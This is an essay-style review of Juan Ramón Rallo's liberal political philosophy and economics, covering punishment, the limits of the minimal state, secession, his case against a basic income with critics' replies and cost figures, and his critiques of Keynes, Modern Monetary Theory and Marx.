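Damm's lecture deals mainly with what happens after someone violates a right. The offender should first give back what he took or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. But a thief who only has to return the money when caught risks nothing by trying, so he must also be punished in proportion to the harm. According to Video Highlight, the liberal order should generally prefer fines to prison, because judges make mistakes and prisons are expensive. A court can refund an innocent person's fine but can't give back time spent in prison. However, a fine that ruins a poor offender may hardly affect a rich one.

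Under this principle, an act without a victim is not a crime. That includes drug use, prostitution between consenting adults and euthanasia at a person's own request. The principle depends on real consent, which is an issue in the debate over selling organs because a debtor might agree under pressure.

Pollution is harder to fit in, because a factory can injure its neighbours without intending to. Damm says the owner can find a cleaner method, pay the neighbours for their agreement, or pay a tax that the government passes on to them. These solutions work well for one factory and a village. With car exhaust or carbon dioxide, nearly everyone is both a polluter and a victim, and no driver can negotiate with millions of people. A government that took the duty of reparation seriously would have to measure the damage, tax it and distribute the proceeds, which could make it considerably larger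 than the word "minimal" suggests.

### How far limited government goes

Legal equality rules out natural political authority. Following Huemer, Rallo argues that rulers may not do what would be wrong for anyone else to do. Any use of force by a government therefore needs to be justified.

The explanation for police and courts is that the government acts for the victims. In Damm's account, the right to punish belongs first to the person who suffered the wrong. But victims judge their own cases poorly and accused people deserve a hearing, so an impartial authority can exercise the right more fairly. That authority needs laws, police, judges and people to carry out the sentences. Since the police may do only what a victim could rightly have done, they need no special privilege. The same reasoning allows an army for defence, but not a state school or a ban on cannabis.

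Taxes do not fit this explanation. If Ana hires a guard for her street, she may not force her neighbours to share the cost, even if they are safer as a result. By Rallo's rule of equality, an official may not do so either. According to Video Highlight's *1 sesión Los diez principios básicos del orden político liberal*, Damm defends compulsory payment with the free-rider argument. People who pay nothing still benefit when the police deter burglars, so if payment were voluntary, many would leave it to others. He also sees that protection starts to look like extortion if the threat never ends and the payments continue indefinitely. He compares taxpayers to the villagers in Akira Kurosawa's film *Seven Samurai*, who hire warriors to protect them from bandits.

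The free-rider argument shows that a tax may be useful, but not that it respects the rights of someone who refuses to pay. This is probably the weakest point in the case for a minimal state on Rallo's principles. In an earlier book, *Una revolución liberal para España* (2014), he defended a smaller state by its results. Planeta de Libros, the publisher, summarises the book's message as the claim that lower taxes, spending and regulation would make all citizens much better off. An argument from results can justify a small tax for police, but also a larger one for vaccination if the benefits are great enough, so it doesn't set a firm limit.

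Huerta de Soto told Acrata that liberals have failed to limit government because it cannot be done, and that they should move on to anarcho-capitalism, in which private firms would provide even police and courts. The philosopher Anthony de Jasay had similar doubts. *¿Es posible el gobierno limitado?* (2017), an article in Procesos de Mercado, quotes his view that it is wishful thinking to expect beautiful liberal constitutions to restrain the state. The growth of public spending in almost every rich democracy during the twentieth century supports both men. But many of the same countries protect free speech and religious liberty better than they did in 1900, so legal limits can work when voters care about them. Anarcho-capitalists also have to explain why the strongest protection firm would not become a state itself.

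People may also limit a government by leaving it. The liberal order in Rallo's book contains many political communities with different rules, and people can join the one that suits them. Libertarians often extend this freedom to secession. Geoffrey Neale, president of the International Alliance of Libertarian Parties, endorsed a book on self-determination by the Spanish libertarian Juan Pina, and objected that states grant self-determination only to the whole population they control. If individuals are sovereign, as Rallo holds, the right to secede should belong to them rather than to nations. Each Catalan would then have the right to choose whether to leave Spain, even if the Spanish state or a Catalan majority disagreed.

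Mises, who defended secession in the 1920s, thought it should stop at the smallest district able to run its own administration. Without some limit, a single household could declare independence, stop paying taxes and still enjoy the safety its neighbours pay for. If people can leave only by emigrating, however, they have to give up their homes and jobs to escape a tax they never agreed to. They also need another community to admit them, and a community that is a free association may refuse.

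## Arguments on basic income, money and Marx

Rallo (2015), in *Contra la renta básica*, turned the liberal objection to forced redistribution against one policy: a regular cash payment from the state to every resident, with no test of means or work. Most of his other economics books deal with the financial crisis, public spending or rival schools of economics. In order of publication, the main ones are:

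- *Una crisis y cinco errores* (2009), written with Carlos Rodríguez Braun, is about mistaken beliefs concerning the financial crisis.
- *El liberalismo no es pecado* (2011), also with Rodríguez Braun, is an introduction to economics in five lessons.
- *Los errores de la vieja economía* (2011) is a critique of John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*.
- *Una alternativa liberal para salir de la crisis* (2012) is a case for more market and less state as Spain's way out of recession.
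- *Una revolución liberal para España* (2014) is a plan for a much smaller Spanish state.
- *Contra la renta básica* (2015) is a case against state redistribution in general and a basic income in particular.
- *La pizarra de Juan Ramón Rallo* (2016) is a popular book about myths of the Spanish economy.
- *Contra la Teoría Monetaria Moderna* (2017) is a reply to economists who think that a state with its own currency cannot run out of money.
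- *Una crítica a la teoría monetaria de Mises* (2019) is a revision of the Austrian School's own theory of money and credit.
- *Anti-Marx* (2022) is a long critique of Karl Marx's economics.

### Who may be made to pay for whom

Basic income has attracted liberals as well as social democrats, communists, feminists and environmentalists. Rallo thinks it will probably become the most important redistributive policy of the century. He asks whether it is good for growth and jobs, but his main reason for rejecting it is moral. The argument has four premises:

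1. People have their own plans for life, and a just society lets them pursue those plans without violent interference.
2. A good aim does not justify the means. Solidarity is a praiseworthy aim, but it has to come about by permissible means.
3. The state would pay for a basic income out of taxes, which it collects by force. Taxpayers would therefore have to put other people's plans before their own.
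4. No rival political philosophy gives a good enough reason for making them do so.

If these premises are true, a basic income is unjust even if a country can afford it and it ends poverty. To support the fourth premise, Rallo criticises social democracy, republicanism, communism, utilitarianism, feminism and environmentalism in turn.

Republicanism, here the view that people are free only if nobody else has them in their power, is the most important of these in the Spanish debate. Raventós (2019) defends basic income on this ground in *Renta básica (incondicional)*. Daniel Raventós teaches at the University of Barcelona and is president of the Red Renta Básica, the Spanish network of basic income supporters. He argues that only material independence makes a person fully free. A worker without savings has a legal right to refuse a bad job, but cannot use it if refusing means losing a home.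 Ordinary benefits arrive after someone has failed in the labour market and proved it to an official. Raventós wants the income guaranteed beforehand, so that nobody has to beg for it.

Rallo answers all his opponents that only liberalism allows each person to develop without violent interference in anyone else's life. An employer who offers low wages does not use violence, whereas a tax collector ultimately can. The two sides therefore disagree about what freedom is, and no estimate of what a basic income would cost could settle that. Raventós describes the worker's position better, since someone whose only option is bad is in a weak position to bargain. But this shows only that people need security, not that a surgeon with a large salary should receive the same payment. To justify paying the surgeon too, Raventós points to what goes wrong when officials decide who qualifies.

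A narrower objection is that a basic income would make people who work support people who could work but prefer not to. Arcarons, Raventós and Torrens (2018), in *La Renta Básica, ¿da igual?*, dismiss this appeal to reciprocity because it counts only paid employment and ignores housework and volunteering. That is a good reply in the case of a parent at home with small children, but it doesn't answer the objection to paying the same income to a healthy adult who does no work of any kind.

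### An objection from within the Austrian School

Rallo's third premise also seems to rule out taxes that he accepts. Miguel Anxo Bastos, who teaches at the University of Santiago de Compostela, made this point in a friendly review with the same title as the book, *Contra la renta básica* (Bastos Boubeta, 2015). He called the book a major work by a great Austrian economist. He also joked that every Austrian economist is cursed to contradict himself somewhere, and he found Rallo's contradiction in his support for a minimum income.

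Rallo would give this minimum income (*renta mínima de inserción*) only to people in need who meet strict criteria. Bastos objected that somebody still has to earn the money and hand it over. A very poor society could not pay it, he argued, so it cannot be a right that holds everywhere and at all times. He added that a nation of egoists would never vote for such a benefit, while a generous nation would not need it. Churches, charities and associations would help the poor, as they did in Rallo's own historical examples, when people were much poorer than today. Officials would have to check the criteria, and stricter criteria would mean more paperwork. Bastos also feared the precedent, because in his view the modest welfare provision of 1900 opened the way to a state that now supports even large corporations.

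The dilemma leaves out people who are willing to help the poor as long as others do too. The free-rider argument that Arturo Damm used to defend taxes for the police also applies to them, and it gives Rallo a possible defence of the minimum income. But if the state may tax people to meet a need that private giving would leave unmet, then Rallo agrees with supporters of basic income that redistribution is permissible, and differs from them over how large the payment should be and who should get it. Bastos therefore seems to be right on the main point.

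Rallo maintains that not everyone could enjoy a basic income at the same time, because a large group has to keep working to pay for it. Bastos liked this argument best because it relies on logic rather than calculation, but he was less convincing here. Everyone could receive the payment at the same time, as long as they did not all stop working. Everyone could not resign from their jobs at once either, yet no liberal wants to abolish the freedom to resign. The argument would defeat a promise that nobody need ever work again, but it has much less force against a payment that most people would receive on top of their wages.

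### Work incentives, taxes and growth

Rallo also tried to show with figures that Spain could not finance a basic income. Bastos considered this the weaker part of the book. He wrote that governments can always think of new taxes, and that Spanish figures from 2015 will mean little to a reader in another country or ten years later. He noticed that Raventós and other critics had concentrated on the figures and had not addressed the philosophy.

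The economic case against a basic income does not depend on any view about rights. It usually has these premises:

1. A payment large enough to live on requires much higher tax rates.
2. Higher rates reduce what people keep from an extra hour of work or an extra euro of investment, so they work and invest less.
3. The payment itself allows some people to leave their jobs or shorten their hours.
4. As people earn less, the same tax rate raises less money, and the government has to increase it again.

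A basic income would therefore cost more than a simple calculation suggests and would slow growth. The size of both effects depends on how much people change their behaviour. The country can afford the policy if they barely change it, but not if they change it a great deal.

The size of the tax rise depends on the cost, which the two sides often measure differently. The gross cost is the payment multiplied by the number of recipients. The net cost is the amount that moves from one group of people to another, after subtracting what each person gets back. The example below uses invented figures for a country of five people. Each receives €6,000 a year, funded by a new 25 per cent tax on earnings.

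| Earnings | Basic income | New tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €6,000 | €0 | +€6,000 |
| €10,000 | €6,000 | €2,500 | +€3,500 |
| €20,000 | €6,000 | €5,000 | +€1,000 |
| €30,000 | €6,000 | €7,500 | −€1,500 |
| €60,000 | €6,000 | €15,000 | −€9,000 |

The gross cost is €30,000, a quarter of the five people's total earnings. The net cost is €10,500, which the two highest earners lose and the other three gain. The state takes the remaining €19,500 from people and returns it to the same people. It could produce the same final incomes by collecting €10,500 from the top two and paying it to the others, which is how a negative income tax works. The American economist Milton Friedman, whom many liberals admire, proposed such a tax.

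Supporters say that critics quote the gross cost to make a basic income look impossible. *No son 188.000 millones* (2017), a reply to the research department of the bank BBVA, gives a gross cost of €280 billion for Spain in 2010, excluding the Basque Country and Navarre. BBVA subtracted €92 billion for benefits that the basic income would replace and arrived at €188 billion. Arcarons and colleagues argue that the relevant figure is the extra tax the rich would pay minus what they would receive, which they put at about 3 per cent of GDP. They directed their criticism at BBVA, not Rallo. On the left, an advocate of a state job guarantee who had debated the three economists in La Marea still disagreed with them after Raventós tried to clear up what he saw as the critics' confusion over funding.

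Net cost is the right measure of how much richer or poorer the policy makes people, but it doesn't capture incentives, which depend on the tax rate needed to cover the gross cost. In the illustration, the person who earns €20,000 gains €1,000 overall but keeps 25 cents less of every additional euro. If all five people respond by earning 10 per cent less, the tax raises only €27,000, and the government needs a rate of almost 28 per cent to keep its promise. So a critic who cites the gross cost may be exaggerating the burden on taxpayers but still be right to worry about how they will react.

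Arcarons, Raventós and Torrens (2018), in *Realmente*, defended a basic income plan for Spain with a single income tax rate of 49 per cent, which they had tested on almost two million tax returns. They calculated that about 80 per cent of the population would gain and the richest 20 per cent would lose. The Gini index of income inequality, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, would fall from 0.37 to 0.25, close to Scandinavian levels. They stressed that 49 per cent is only the nominal rate, because the basic income is tax-free and offsets much of the tax.

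The newspaper Cinco Días had replied with the case of a single employee on €30,000, whose income tax would rise from €4,940 to €7,229. The new figure already allows for a basic income of about €7,470, since tax at 49 per cent on that salary is €14,700. The employee's net income would fall by 9 per cent. The tax data place someone on €30,000 in the top fifth, though few people would call that person rich. Arcarons and colleagues blamed this on tax evasion by the really rich, and proposed a 1 per cent tax on the wealth of the richest tenth to compensate the losers further down. That would deal with the loss of income, but the employee would still keep only 51 cents of an extra euro, compared with roughly 70 under the existing tax. The plan also assumes that people would go on earning the same, because it applies new rates to incomes they had already declared.

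For people on low incomes the incentives are reversed, which is a serious problem for Rallo's conditional alternative. Raventós describes an unemployed person in Navarre who receives a guaranteed income of €600 a month. With a part-time job at €400, the benefit falls to €520, for a total of €920. With a full-time job at €800, it falls to €160, for a total of €960. Working twenty more hours a week therefore adds €40 a month, an effective tax of 90 per cent on the additional wages. In another of his cases, a Catalan family on a benefit of €1,200 stops a member from taking a summer job because it would lose the benefit and have to wait six months to get it back. With a basic income, the person in Navarre would keep about half of the extra wages instead of a tenth.

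Conditional benefits also fail to reach many of the people they are meant for. Catalonia introduced a new one in September 2017 and expected it to reach more than 70,000 additional families. Arcarons and colleagues reported that only 5,023 new people had received it by the end of April 2018. A government could reduce the first problem by withdrawing the money more slowly, and the second by simplifying the forms. But slower withdrawal means paying people with higher wages, which makes the benefit more expensive and more like a basic income.

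Evidence on how basic income affects work supports neither side as strongly as their books suggest. In *Sobre algunas críticas a la renta básica incondicional* (2017), Arcarons, Raventós and Torrens wrote that every study and experiment contradicts the claim that people would work less. Finland's trial of 2017 and 2018, which gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, found a very small rise in employment. In the United States, however, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, a modest reduction. Neither trial raised taxes, so neither tested the part of the policy most likely to discourage higher earners.

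The supporters have revised their plan since Rallo wrote, in a 2023 book from Deusto, which also publishes him. According to Braña Pino (2024), in *En defensa de la renta básica*, the new plan replaces the single tax rate with eight brackets and adds taxes on wealth and carbon dioxide. It would still fall short by 0.49 to 0.82 per cent of GDP, depending on the size of the payment, but further environmental taxes could cover this. New arrivals would wait three years before receiving anything, which partly addresses a concern Rallo shares about offering the payment to immigrants. Braña Pino, who worked on earlier versions of the estimates, thinks that Spain can clearly finance a basic income if it accepts the tax reforms, and that the real dispute is over values. Rallo and Bastos, who disagree with him on most other points, also think the dispute is over values.

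The 2017 article mentions Rallo only in passing. Arcarons and colleagues place him in an "anti-democratic" liberal school and attribute to him the view that public spending should not exceed 5 per cent of GDP. Spain spends more than twice that on pensions alone. That limit would rule out a basic income under any method of accounting, though it might leave room for a small benefit for the very poor. Spanish trade unions, for example, proposed a minimum income that would have cost up to €15 billion a year, a little over 1 per cent of GDP.

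### Keynes and the causes of unemployment

In *Los errores de la vieja economía*, Rallo criticised Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), which gave governments their best-known reason to spend more in a recession. Keynes argued that unemployment can stay high because people and firms spend too little. If households try to save more, shops sell less and dismiss staff, who then spend less too. Lower interest rates may not be enough to revive investment when firms expect poor sales, so Keynes thought the state should step in.

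Rallo mainly argues that Keynes mistook a problem with what the economy produces for a general lack of spending. This fits the Austrian account of the business cycle, which holds that public spending after a housing boom only keeps bricklayers in a trade with too many workers.

Spain's crisis gives this view some support, since construction alone lost well over a million jobs. But unemployment reached 26 per cent by 2013, and people also lost jobs in shops, offices and factories that had little to do with housing. If the main problem had been workers in the wrong trades, employers in the right ones should have been short of staff and raising wages. Instead, vacancies were scarce almost everywhere, as Keynes's theory would predict. A country can have both workers in the wrong trades and weak demand, and weak demand may make it harder to move those workers, because a bricklayer has little reason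 to retrain when few employers are hiring.

### Modern Monetary Theory

Modern Monetary Theory goes further than Keynes. It holds that a state that issues its own currency, and borrows in it, can always pay its bills by creating more money, so it does not need to collect taxes before it spends. Taxes make people want the currency, because people need it to pay their taxes, and remove spending power when prices start to rise. On this view, the true limit on public spending is the supply of workers, materials and machines. Many supporters want the state to use this freedom to offer a job to anyone who wants one.

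In his book's subtitle, Rallo objects that printing money does cause inflation and that citizens do pay for public debt. The two claims are connected because, if a government repays its debts with new money and prices rise, savers pay through lost purchasing power, even though parliament never voted to tax them.

Supporters of the theory can answer that they never denied the danger of inflation. They say that new money raises prices when spending exceeds what the economy can produce, but need not while many workers are idle. Japan is their best example. Its public debt is more than twice its annual output, and its central bank has bought much of that debt, yet prices hardly rose in the two decades before 2022. Rallo's warning is more persuasive as a point about politics. A government may discover that it has reached the limit only when prices are already rising, and few governments like to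 raise taxes quickly then. The question is also somewhat remote in Spain, which uses the euro and cannot issue it at will.

### Marx and the source of profit

Rallo criticised Marx's theory of alienation in *Contra la renta básica*, and Bastos called this critique one of the book's small jewels. In *Anti-Marx* he later criticised Marx's whole system, above all the labour theory of value. Marx held that a product's value depends on the labour time normally needed to make it. If a worker adds €100 of value in a day and is paid €80, the employer keeps €20. On Marx's theory all the new value comes from labour, so the €20 comes from unpaid work, and profit as such is exploitation.

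Rallo's central claim is that labour is not the source of value. Buyers pay for goods because they want them and the goods are scarce. In the usual example, a bottle of wine that has spent ten years in a cellar may sell for far more than a new one, although it has needed hardly any work in the meantime. Its owner has waited for the money and risked the wine going bad. Rallo argues that capitalists contribute in the same way when they pay wages months before a product sells, or when it may not sell at all. He therefore sees part or all of the €20 as payment for time and risk.

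This is a strong argument against the labour theory of value, which most economists gave up long ago. But the charge of exploitation can survive without that theory. G. A. Cohen, himself a Marxist, argued in 1979 that it was false and that socialists did not need it. Socialists object that workers make the product while the owners of the means of production receive part of its value. Waiting and risk may explain why capital earns a return, but not why some people have capital to invest while others have only their labour to sell. To answer that, a liberal has to show that the owners meet the rules for a just title.
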